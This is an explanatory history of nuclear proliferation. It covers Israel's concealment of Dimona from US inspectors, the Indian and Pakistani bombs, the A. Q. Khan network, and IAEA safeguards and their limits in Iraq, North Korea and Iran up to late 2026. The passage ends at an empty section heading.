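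David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, wanted nuclear weapons as a last resort for a small country whose neighbours rejected its existence. In the spring of 1963, after Egypt, Syria and Iraq proclaimed a military union to liberate Palestine, he wrote to President Kennedy about "another Holocaust" and asked for security guarantees. Kennedy refused because he thought such an open show of favour would damage American relations with the Arab states, according to letters published by the National Security Archive (2019), a research group. It is unclear whether Ben-Gurion really feared the union or was trying to distract Kennedy from Israel's new reactor. A few months earlier, Kennedy had privately told Golda Meir, then foreign minister, that the United States would support Israel if it was invaded, but this was not a treaty.

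The reactor project began in 1955 as a secret feasibility study. Shimon Peres, the young official in charge, thought Israel should buy as complete a nuclear package as possible from abroad. Israel first asked the United States for a 10-megawatt heavy-water reactor. The Americans wanted strict safeguards because such a reactor makes plutonium, and Israel dropped the request. It then turned to France, its partner in the 1956 Suez campaign against Egypt, and signed a secret agreement in 1957. Norway agreed to sell the heavy water in 1959. *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015) explains that Israel also bought a small American research reactor, partly as camouflage.

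Besides the reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, France supplied a six-storey underground plant for separating plutonium, which very few people in France or Israel knew about. Some American officials suspected that Israel had also obtained weapons-grade uranium from a plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, where inspectors in the 1960s found hundreds of pounds missing. History News Network's *Was U.S. Highly Enriched Uranium Diverted to Israel's Nuclear Weapons Program?* reports that senior officials believed American citizens had helped Israeli intelligence. Whether Israel took the uranium is still unsettled, but it did not need it for its first devices, which had plutonium cores from Dimona.

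### What the American inspectors saw

American diplomats noticed the construction site from a helicopter in September 1960, and their Israeli host told them it was a textile plant. By December US intelligence knew it was a reactor. One report that month listed a plutonium separation plant, but according to later estimates, Israel had not yet decided to build one. Cohen and Burr think pressure on France and Norway might have ended the project if the Americans had found it a year or two earlier.

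Kennedy pressed Israel hardest. In July 1963 he warned the new prime minister, Levi Eshkol, that American support for Israel could be "seriously jeopardized" without reliable information about Dimona. He demanded inspections twice a year, because a State Department memorandum had warned that Israel could otherwise remove fuel from the reactor every six months to get the most material for weapons-grade plutonium. Eshkol took more than six weeks to answer, and accepted regular visits in principle without promising two a year. The Americans had visited Dimona in 1961 and 1962, and from 1964 to 1969 they visited once a year.

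Israel prepared for weeks before each visit. Staff described Dimona as a training centre for a future nuclear power industry, disguised parts of the site, and walled off the lift to the underground plant, according to an Israeli documentary cited in Egypt Independent's *60 years of denial about Israel's nuclear weapons program* (2026). Cohen and Burr (2025), in *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb*, set the inspectors' reports beside what Israel was doing at the time:

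| Year | What the American team reported | What Israel had done |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | No near-term possibility of a weapons programme | Finished the underground separation plant |
| 1966 | No evidence of weapons work, though a "bare possibility" of about 3 kg of plutonium | Started producing weapons-grade plutonium |
| April 1967 | No reprocessing plant existing or under construction at Dimona | Was weeks away from assembling its first devices |

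When the inspectors asked what would happen to the used fuel, Dimona's director said it would probably go back to France. Israel instead reprocessed it every six months, the interval the State Department had worried about. The visits also lacked the bookkeeping that IAEA safeguards rely on. In 1963, an official of the US Atomic Energy Commission had pointed out that visitors who could not see the reactor's records could not account for its material, so their visits would not show that Israel was keeping it out of weapons.

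Another warning came from Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, who reported in the mid-1960s that Israeli scientists were "very certain that such weapons were necessary", according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Duplicity and Self-Deception*. In March 1967 a State Department intelligence memo passed on a claim from sources in Tel Aviv that Israel could assemble a weapon in six to eight weeks, though the memo's author doubted it. Just before the war that June, Israel assembled two or three devices and planned to explode one as a demonstration if the country seemed about to fall. Outsiders learned of this only in 2017.

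### The understanding between Nixon and Meir

By late 1968 American officials had largely stopped believing Israel's cover story for its nuclear program. Israel wanted F-4 Phantom jets, and Paul Warnke, a senior Pentagon official, tried to make the sale conditional on Israel signing the NPT. He failed, and the talks turned to Israel's promise not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. Warnke said that having all the parts of a weapon would count as introducing one. Yitzhak Rabin, Israel's ambassador, said that only a test or a public acknowledgement would. The two governments signed the sale agreement without resolving the disagreement, and each kept its own definition.

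The argument continued under President Richard Nixon, when the Pentagon wanted to use the Phantoms, which Israel had not yet received, as leverage. Deputy Defense Secretary David Packard wrote that without pressure the United States would join "a conspiracy with Israel". Burr and Cohen (2014) find that nearly all the senior officials wanted Israel to sign the treaty and stop its weapons work, but disagreed about how hard to push. Nixon ruled out using the jets. Kissinger, by then his national security adviser, had written in a draft memo that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself".

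Nixon met Meir, now prime minister, alone on 26 September 1969. No record of the conversation has turned up in either country's archives, so historians infer the bargain from later papers. According to the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006), these suggest that Meir promised not to test, declare or otherwise reveal a weapon, and that Nixon stopped pressing her. In February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that Israel would not sign the NPT. The White House then ended the Dimona visits without telling the officials who arranged them, one of whom was still trying that June to schedule the next visit.

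Kennedy's pressure failed partly because he asked for inspections, and Israel could fake what inspectors saw. Nixon's government had better leverage but did not use it. Using it might not have worked anyway, since by 1969 Israel would have had to give up devices it already had. A failed attempt would have caused a quarrel with an ally, while keeping the weapons secret did Nixon very little harm.

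Both governments have kept to the arrangement. In June 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio went unusually far when Representative Joaquin Castro asked him whether Israel had nuclear weapons, answering, "I think most of the world assesses that they do." Castro had led 30 House Democrats in asking the administration for information about the arsenal. *Democratic Lawmakers Challenge U.S. Policy on Israeli Nuclear Weapons* (Rostampour, 2026) reports their argument that the United States could not have a coherent policy on Iran's nuclear work while keeping silent about Israel's. The silence also has practical uses, since an open admission could trigger American sanctions meant for countries that seek the bomb and might push other governments in the region to build their own.

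### India and the Chinese bomb

In October 1962 Chinese troops attacked India along the Himalayan border and defeated its army in a month. China exploded its first nuclear device on 16 October 1964. Lal Bahadur Shastri, who had become India's prime minister that June, did not want a bomb, but many politicians in his party did.

Shastri first looked for protection, and in London that December he raised the idea that the nuclear powers might jointly protect countries without nuclear weapons. President Lyndon Johnson had already offered "strong support" to any such country facing nuclear blackmail, without saying what the support would be. In 1967 Indira Gandhi, Shastri's successor, sent her senior aide L. K. Jha to Moscow and Washington to ask for a firmer promise, but he came back without one. India's request was harder to grant because India wanted to stay outside both Cold War blocs and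 therefore needed a promise from both superpowers at once. Neither would commit to fighting China on India's behalf. India then refused to sign the NPT, which would have let China keep its weapons while forbidding India to build any.

India already had the plutonium. Canada had agreed in 1955 to give it a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States supplied the heavy water. The agreements required peaceful use but not inspections, since the IAEA did not yet exist. CIRUS could make roughly 9 kg of plutonium a year, a little more than one significant quantity. Indian engineers finished a reprocessing plant next to the reactor in the mid-1960s.

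On 18 May 1974 India exploded a plutonium device underground at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert, and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, had warned Gandhi in 1971 that Canada would reconsider its nuclear help if India used the reactor for any explosive device. She had replied that there was no need to interpret the agreements for a hypothetical case. Canada cut off its help after the test, and supplier countries began to tighten their export rules. According to Asterisk, the CIA now thought that ten other countries had the means and the motive to build a bomb. The agency had earlier expected only one more by 1976.

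### Scientists, prestige and the long Indian delay

India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, ten years after China did, and did not test again until 1998. This timing is hard to explain by fear of China alone, and George Perkovich made it the central puzzle of his 1999 history, *India's Nuclear Bomb*. He argued that the threat from India's neighbours does not explain when India acted or what it built, though he did not deny that those neighbours were dangerous.

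Perkovich gave India's scientists much of the credit for the bomb. Homi Bhabha, who founded India's atomic energy programme, said on the radio eight days after the Chinese test that a bomb as powerful as 10,000 tons of TNT would cost about $350,000. He took the figure from American estimates for explosives used in civil engineering. It left out the reactor, the reprocessing plant and any means of delivering the bomb, so it made the weapon look cheaper than it was. Shastri agreed soon afterwards to let Bhabha study peaceful explosions. After Bhabha died in a plane crash in 1966, his successor Vikram Sarabhai opposed the work, but the physicist Raja Ramanna and a few colleagues carried on. By 1972 they could offer Gandhi a device that was nearly ready.

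She consulted only a handful of advisers and scientists. The armed forces had almost no part in the decision and no plan for using the weapon, which suggests that deterring China was not her main aim. Perkovich also stressed the leaders' wish to show that a former colony could master the most advanced technology and would not accept a lower rank than the five nuclear powers. They also had moral doubts about nuclear weapons and worried about the cost, which helps explain why they stopped after one explosion.

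The security account is stronger for the later period. In the 1980s India learned that Pakistan was close to a bomb, and by the end of the decade Rajiv Gandhi, Indira's son, had approved work on usable weapons. On 11 and 13 May 1998 a new government under Atal Bihari Vajpayee announced five nuclear tests. Vajpayee wrote to President Bill Clinton that China had nuclear weapons, had attacked India in 1962 and had helped Pakistan become a nuclear power too. But the forerunner of his party, the Hindu nationalist BJP, had already called for an Indian bomb in the 1960s. His government also ordered the tests within weeks of taking office, though neither neighbour had done anything new that was big enough to explain the hurry.

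India also had reason to test soon because it expected growing diplomatic pressure to give up testing for good. The NPT had become permanent in 1995, and the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests could not take effect until India ratified it. In December 1995 American satellites spotted preparations at Pokhran, and Clinton's government talked India out of testing. Before the 1998 tests, engineers hid their work from the satellites. The sanctions that followed hurt less than many Indians had feared, and the United States lifted most of them in 2001.

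Perkovich's account fits 1974 better than 1998. A government motivated only by fear of China would have wanted aircraft or missiles to carry its weapon, and India had neither ready in 1974. But the scientists could succeed only because no one had given India a security guarantee, which left their opponents without a good alternative for responding to China's bomb.

### Pakistan after 1971

Pakistan had a clearer reason, its defeat by India in December 1971. India helped East Pakistan, home to more than half of Pakistan's people, break away as Bangladesh, and took tens of thousands of Pakistani soldiers prisoner. Pakistan's alliance with the United States and friendship with China had not prevented the defeat. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who took power afterward, called his scientists together in January 1972 and asked them for a bomb. He had said years earlier that Pakistanis would eat grass or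 leaves if they had to in order to get one. The work had been under way for more than two years when India's nuclear explosion in 1974 made it more urgent.

Bhutto first planned to make plutonium with a reprocessing plant from France. Under American pressure, France abandoned the sale in 1978, but by then Pakistan was also pursuing uranium enrichment. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist at a Dutch firm that worked for the European enrichment company Urenco, had copied centrifuge designs and lists of suppliers. He brought them home at the end of 1975 and soon ran his own enrichment plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad. His buyers ordered parts from many European companies, often choosing ones that export rules did not cover. Khan later wrote that China had also supplied a bomb design and enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons. China has denied this.

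In April 1979 President Carter cut off most aid to Pakistan under an American law restricting aid to countries that imported enrichment equipment. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan as a route for weapons to the Afghan resistance. Carter's adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski wrote within days that policy towards Pakistan "cannot be dictated by our nonproliferation policy". In 1981 the Reagan administration arranged $3.2 billion in aid over six years, and Congress suspended the sanctions.

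A 1985 law, the Pressler amendment, allowed aid only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not have a nuclear explosive device. Reagan and his successor, George H. W. Bush, certified this through 1989, although US intelligence agencies reported that Pakistan was very close to having one. The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. In October 1990 Bush refused to certify, and aid stopped. Pakistan had probably been able to assemble a weapon for several years by then, so the sanctions returned too late to prevent one.

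After India's tests in May 1998, Clinton repeatedly telephoned Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif and offered aid and aircraft if Pakistan did not test in response, but he did not offer to defend Pakistan against India. Pakistan announced six tests on 28 and 30 May, matching India's five that month and one in 1974.

### Khan's customers

Khan had built a purchasing network to supply Kahuta, and from the late 1980s he used it to sell nuclear technology to other countries. Iran was the first known customer. Its officials met members of the network in Dubai in 1987 and bought centrifuge drawings and sample parts, and in the mid-1990s they bought parts for about 500 centrifuges. In 1990 an intermediary offered Iraq a bomb design, but the Iraqis suspected a trap and the Gulf War ended the contact. North Korea received about two dozen centrifuges, according to the memoirs of Pervez Musharraf, who ruled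 Pakistan from 1999 to 2008. Libya was the last and largest buyer, and its order led to the network's exposure.

By then the business no longer depended on Pakistan's workshops. A trading company in Dubai handled orders, a factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts, and engineers in Switzerland, South Africa and Turkey supplied the rest. None of them needed to know the whole project, and a customs officer inspecting one shipment would see only tubes, pumps or electrical equipment.

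Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004 and said he had acted without the government's permission. Musharraf pardoned him the next day and never let foreign investigators question him. Khan later withdrew the confession. It is hard to believe nobody in the army knew about the North Korean deal, since Pakistan was buying North Korean missiles at the same time and military aircraft carried goods between the two countries. The Libyan sales look more like private business and are harder to connect with any Pakistani interest.

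Iran, Libya and North Korea all belonged to the NPT when they dealt with Khan. Pakistan's programme, which the treaty did not cover, had become a supplier to countries that had promised not to build weapons. The United States had eased its pressure on the programme while Khan was building it up.

### What acceptance cost the treaty

In July 2005 President George W. Bush agreed to open civilian nuclear trade with India. He wanted closer relations with a large democracy next to China. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting countries formed in response to India's 1974 test, had a rule against selling reactors or fuel to any non-nuclear-weapon state that did not accept inspection of all its nuclear work. On 6 September 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the group exempted India.

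In return, India promised to put 14 of its 22 reactors under IAEA safeguards and to continue its voluntary halt to testing. It kept the other eight reactors and all its weapons plants closed to inspectors. Supporters of the deal argued that India would never disarm, that, unlike Pakistan, it had not sold weapons technology, and that some inspection was better than none. Opponents said that imported fuel would free India's scarce domestic uranium for bombs, and that India was receiving what other countries had given up nuclear weapons to get.

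The fear about uranium is hard to test. In 2008, outside analysts estimated that India and Pakistan had about 60 warheads each. India's arsenal has since roughly tripled, but Pakistan's has grown nearly as fast without any exemption, so the deal cannot be the main reason. The damage to the bargain is easier to see. Pakistan demanded the same treatment and has blocked talks on a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons. China later sold Pakistan more power reactors, saying that an older agreement covered them.

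Israel's position has damaged the treaty more at its review conferences. Arab governments accepted the NPT's permanent extension in 1995 alongside a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons, but little has come of it. The 2015 review conference failed when the United States blocked a proposal for a meeting on such a zone, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026). In 2026 the American delegation insisted on a line stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded plants. Its complaint was stronger because Israel has nuclear weapons and has never accepted the treaty.

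### Three arsenals and the fighting of May 2025

Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimate the three arsenals as follows:

| Country | Material in first devices | First device or announced test | Warheads, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Plutonium from CIRUS | Test in 1974 | About 190 |
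| Pakistan | Uranium enriched at Kahuta | Tests in 1998 | About 170 |
| Israel | Plutonium from Dimona | Devices in 1967, no announced test | About 90 |

India's stockpile grew slightly in 2025. India had long kept its warheads and missiles apart in peacetime, but it may have begun to send a few warheads to sea on one submarine. Kristensen and Korda expect Pakistan's arsenal to grow over the next decade. The size of Israel's arsenal is the least certain of the three because the government publishes nothing about it. New construction at Dimona could be a replacement for the old reactor, though The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's nuclear arsenal in focus amid questions over Dimona construction* reports that researchers cannot tell its purpose from satellite images.

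In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them Indian tourists, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck targets across the border, and the two countries fought for four days in their most serious conflict in decades. Indian aircraft and missiles hit Pakistani air and missile bases that Kristensen and Korda believe have nuclear roles. India used only conventional weapons, but a Pakistani commander under attack might not have been able to tell whether India was trying to destroy Pakistan's nuclear forces. Both governments took steps to keep the fighting conventional, and a ceasefire began on 10 May.

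India's nuclear weapons had not deterred the gunmen or whoever sent them, and India bombed Pakistan's bases even though Pakistan had nuclear weapons too. Pakistani troops had likewise crossed into the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both countries tested nuclear weapons. Some scholars think nuclear weapons even encourage such attacks, because each side expects the other to stop short of a full war.

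Pakistan, however, built its bomb to prevent another defeat like that of 1971, not to prevent air strikes, and India has not tried to conquer or divide the country since. In 2025 India attacked from a distance and did not send its army across the border. Pakistani planners would expect a working deterrent to produce that restraint, but India had little to gain from occupying Pakistani territory and might have kept its army at home anyway. Israel's arsenal has also failed to prevent some attacks. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973, and in 2026 Iran fired missiles at Dimona itself, according to a letter from Rep. Joaquin Castro's office.

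## What happens when a member of the treaty cheats or leaves?

Iraq, North Korea and Iran all joined the NPT and then hid nuclear work from the IAEA. Inspectors learned of Iraq's programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, found North Korea's declaration to be false within months of receiving it, and are still trying to account for Iran's uranium.

### Iraq's hidden programme

Iraq ratified the NPT in 1969. In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and checked the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on enrichment in other buildings at the site. Inspectors did not enter those buildings, because Iraq had declared no nuclear material in them.

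Iraq's main enrichment method used large magnets. Electrically charged uranium atoms curve as they pass through a magnetic field, and the lighter ones curve more sharply, so collectors can catch the two kinds separately. The United States had enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb partly in this way, then dropped the method because it was inefficient. Most governments did not expect anyone to revive it and did little to control exports of the parts.

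After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash effort to make one bomb from the highly enriched uranium in its declared reactor fuel. It hoped to finish before inspectors noticed that the fuel was missing. An American-led coalition began bombing Iraq in January 1991, before its scientists had got far.

The ceasefire terms let inspectors go anywhere in Iraq and destroy what they found. In June 1991, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed trucks rushing enrichment equipment away from a base near Fallujah. In September, a team found weapons documents in Baghdad and refused to give them back, so Iraqi troops held the inspectors in a car park for four days.

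The IAEA's accounts of Iraq's declared fuel had balanced throughout the 1980s, so the agency needed a way to look for what a state had not declared.

### What the Additional Protocol added

The IAEA's Board approved the model text of the Additional Protocol in May 1997. A state that adopts it must describe its whole nuclear industry, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, and enrichment research that uses no nuclear material. It must also report its exports of specialised nuclear equipment, which lets the agency compare one country's sales with the plants another has declared.

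Inspectors can visit places where the state has declared no nuclear material, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already inspecting. They can wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and send the dust to a laboratory, which can measure the enrichment of a single uranium particle too small to see. Enrichment plants shed these particles, and cleaning rarely removes all of them.

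More than 140 states have the Additional Protocol in force. It does not let inspectors search wherever they like, and it gives them little help in detecting bomb design work that involves no nuclear material. But the IAEA can verify much less without it. In June 2026 the agency told its Board that it could not give credible assurance that Iran had no undeclared nuclear material until Iran applied the protocol again.

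### How samples exposed North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors check its nuclear sites until 1992. It declared that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams, far less than the several kilograms needed for a bomb.

Inspectors wiped surfaces in the reprocessing plant at Yongbyon and had laboratories date the plutonium they found. Reactor plutonium contains some plutonium-241, half of which turns into americium-241 in about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows when the plutonium was separated. There are about 5 atoms of americium for every 100 of plutonium-241 after one year, 10 after two, and 16 after three. If North Korea had separated plutonium only once, the samples should all have given the same date. Instead, they pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

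The plutonium in the plant's waste also had a different mix of isotopes from the plutonium North Korea had shown the inspectors. North Korea had therefore separated more than it admitted, but the inspectors could not tell from the samples how much more. American intelligence analysts thought North Korea might have enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

American satellite photographs showed what looked like two hidden waste stores, and in February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of them. North Korea refused. On 12 March it gave notice that it was leaving the NPT, then suspended the notice in June, one day before it was due to take effect. In the spring of 1994, operators unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from the reactor in a way that destroyed the best remaining evidence of its past plutonium production. The Clinton administration considered bombing Yongbyon but feared a war that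 could kill enormous numbers of people in South Korea. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang that June and restarted talks.

### The deal of 1994 and its collapse

Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its reactor and reprocessing plant and stopped building two larger reactors. Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze. The United States promised to arrange for two power reactors of a type less suited to making weapons plutonium, with a target date of 2003. It also promised to arrange for 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first of these reactors was ready. North Korea could delay a full inspection of its past plutonium work until shortly before the main parts for the new reactors arrived.

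Both sides fell short of their commitments. North Korea secretly bought enrichment equipment, including centrifuges from A. Q. Khan. Congress was slow to pay for the oil, and builders did not pour concrete for the first promised reactor until August 2002. That October, American diplomats confronted North Korea about enrichment. They said its officials had admitted to it, which North Korea later denied. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments, and North Korea expelled the inspectors in December.

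On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of the three months' notice in 1993. Other members have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid, and the Security Council imposed no penalty for it. North Korea then reprocessed 8,000 fuel rods, which held enough plutonium for perhaps four to six bombs. The Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea tested its first bomb on 9 October 2006.

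Critics of the Agreed Framework say North Korea took the oil and cheated. Defenders answer that the freeze worked for eight years and that the United States needlessly ended it. The defenders have the better case on the first bombs, because North Korea made them with plutonium that the deal had kept under IAEA seal. The deal also stopped work on the two larger reactors, which could have produced plutonium for dozens of bombs a year but decayed beyond repair. In 2002, North Korea's enrichment work was probably still years from supplying material for a weapon.

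Critics of the 1994 Agreed Framework have a stronger case about what would have happened later. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant with about 2,000 centrifuges. The country might well have built the plant under the deal too, since inspectors had no right to search for it. But cutting off the fuel oil promised in the deal did not stop the enrichment, and it gave North Korea a reason to restart plutonium production. SIPRI estimated in 2025 that North Korea had about 50 warheads and enough fissile material for up to 40 more.

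### Iran and the limits of 2015

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water site at Arak. Under the rules at the time, Iran did not have to describe a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived there, so building Natanz secretly was not in itself a violation. But Iran had imported uranium from China in 1991 and experimented with it without telling the IAEA. Newsday reports that Western officials suspect Iran ran a secret weapons programme until 2003.

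After years of sanctions, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in a July 2015 agreement with the five nuclear-weapon states and Germany. The limits were meant to keep Iran about a year away from having enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. He objected that many of the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles. Iran stayed within the limits for another year and then began to exceed them.

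| | Limit agreed in 2015 | Iran in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | 3.67% for 15 years | Up to 60% |
| Enriched uranium | 300 kg of uranium gas, containing about 203 kg of uranium, for 15 years | About 9,875 kg of uranium |
| Centrifuges | 5,060 enriching uranium, for 10 years | Nearly 22,000 installed |
| Fordow, a plant inside a mountain | No enrichment for 15 years | Enriching to 60% |
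| Additional Protocol | Iran applies it | Not applied since February 2021 |

Iran's stock of enriched uranium was almost 50 times the 2015 limit. This supports the same judgement as in North Korea's case, that leaving the deal made matters worse. The evidence is stronger for Iran because inspectors had not caught it breaking the limits before the United States left. Trump was right that the limits would expire, though. The limit on centrifuges would have ended by now, and those on enrichment and the stockpile would have only a few years left.

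Inspectors separately complained about uranium traces at places Iran had never declared. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) notes that the IAEA paused its investigation of Iran's covert work while the nuclear deal was in effect and began a major new one in 2019. According to the Arms Control Association, the agency's May 2025 report gave clear evidence that Iran had violated its safeguards obligations but found no evidence of a current secret programme.

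### From the strikes of June 2025 to the war of 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance because of the traces. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June.

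Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in early July. In September its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, and IAEA head Rafael Grossi agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. The IAEA (2025) told its Board that inspectors had visited many of the undamaged sites by November. On 20 November the Board passed another resolution demanding information, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day.

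American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, with Grossi advising on inspections. Two days after the second round, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. According to the IAEA, strikes damaged a heavy-water factory, the entrances to the underground plant at Natanz, and a structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr, Iran's only nuclear power station.

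In June the two governments reached an initial deal. Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). But the fighting resumed in September, when American forces destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran struck American targets in Jordan, AP (2026) reported. By 9 November the two sides were negotiating quietly, according to Salem's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (2026). Iran's top security official, however, still refuses to send the uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

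### What inspectors can now account for

Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities and one smaller location to the IAEA. In the quarter before November 2026, inspectors visited only Bushehr, which the strikes had left undamaged (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). They had visited none in the previous quarter.

The IAEA's figures for Iran's enriched uranium stockpile are as of 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg enriched to 60 percent and estimated the rest from operating records. They do not know how much survived, where it is, or whether Iran has enriched it further. The agency believes more than 200 kg remains at one site. Satellite images have shown regular traffic around the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran kept uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent, but they cannot show what the lorries are carrying. The agency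 also does not know exactly where the new Isfahan enrichment plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

The International Atomic Energy Agency has had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so the gap in its knowledge began more than four years before the bombing. The gap matters because a plant that enriches 60 percent uranium to weapons grade could be small. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. Making one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium takes roughly 5,400 units from natural uranium but only about 60 from uranium at 60 percent. If an advanced centrifuge supplies five units a year, 170 of them, less than 1 percent of the number Iran had before the strikes, could do it in about four weeks.

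Iran would then need to turn the gas into metal and build the rest of the weapon. *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (Rauf, 2025) reports that satellite images show the strikes destroyed plants for making uranium metal. But a replacement could also be small, and with inspectors shut out, finding it would depend mostly on intelligence agencies.

### The vote to report Iran

The IAEA's statute requires its Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council, but after finding Iran non-compliant in June 2025, the Board held four more meetings without doing so. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a statement for the four countries behind the resolution, said the Board had been giving Iran time to change course.

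The Board finally voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September 2026. Niger joined Russia and China in voting against, according to Murphy's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran's foreign ministry blamed the alleged non-compliance on the American and Israeli attacks. The attacks cannot explain the original finding, which came a day before the first bombs fell and concerned much older traces. They are a more serious defence of Iran's refusal to admit inspectors since then, because Iran can argue that details of what survived would help its enemies choose targets. The agency answers that war does not suspend the safeguards agreement.

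Referring Iran to the UN Security Council has little practical effect. The Council's earlier sanctions resolutions had already come back into effect in September 2025, after Britain, France and Germany used a provision of the 2015 nuclear deal, and Russia and China can veto new ones.

### Will Iran leave the treaty?

In September 2026, eleven days after the Board's vote, Iranian lawmakers submitted a bill to leave the NPT (Press TV, *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board*, 2026). On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, urged the authorities to consider withdrawal and build "necessary deterrence". The Xinhua dispatch *伊朗专家会议呼吁审议退出《不扩散核武器条约》* (刁 and 沙达提, 2026) also reports that Trump had threatened on 31 October to deal with one or two remaining targets, including underground works at Pickaxe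 Mountain, near Natanz.

The government has been more careful. On 15 November the foreign ministry said that Iran would meet its obligations while it was a member of the treaty, and that other authorities would decide whether it stayed, according to Sputnik Arabic's *الخارجية الإيرانية* (2026). In an interview published on 21 November, Araghchi said that Iran's nuclear doctrine had not changed and that Russia and China opposed changing it, according to Naharnet's *Iran says allies China, Russia oppose change in nuclear doctrine* (2026). Two days later the head of parliament's national security committee said that parliament would quickly pass a withdrawal law once the leadership decided, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026).

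As of 5 December 2026, Iran was still in the treaty. At a conference in Doha that day, Araghchi hinted at a possible change in nuclear doctrine and called the situation "very dangerous" (Ghanem, 2026, *Iran's Araghchi hints at possible shift in nuclear doctrine*). He may have been preparing for such a change or trying to get better terms from the United States. North Korea used a threat to leave the treaty as leverage in 1993 and got a deal.

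If Iran withdrew from the treaty, it would still be legally responsible for violations it committed as a member. Withdrawal would end the IAEA's main legal basis for inspecting the country, though inspectors now see so little that the immediate loss would be small. The greater damage might be that inspectors would be less likely to return.

### The review conference of 2026

The dispute over Iran also contributed to the failure of the NPT's review conference, which ended on 22 May 2026 with the United States and Iran still disagreeing over a sentence ruling out an Iranian bomb. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the final draft forward. He said more than one section had caused difficulties, so Iran may not have been the only obstacle.

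Viet had already cut the draft from 13 pages to eight to try to reach agreement. According to Flatoff and Kimball, he dropped a paragraph on North Korea's weapons and another on the Russian-occupied nuclear power station at Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine, apparently because of Russian objections. Russia had caused the previous conference to fail in 2022 over the same power station. The five nuclear-weapon states also worked together to remove specific disarmament promises, though they agreed on little else.

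Although the 2026 review conference ended without consensus, members still declared their support for the treaty's basic aims. Most of them defended a passage supporting the 1996 ban on nuclear tests, which the United States had tried to remove, and 116 joined a statement on disarmament education. Kimball (2026) concludes in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that members' actions fall short of their stated support for the treaty. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, pointed out in the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) that the failure did not change any member's legal obligations. But after three such failures, members have no recent agreed text to hold a violator to, and the next conference is not until 2031.

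### Does bombing stop a nuclear programme?

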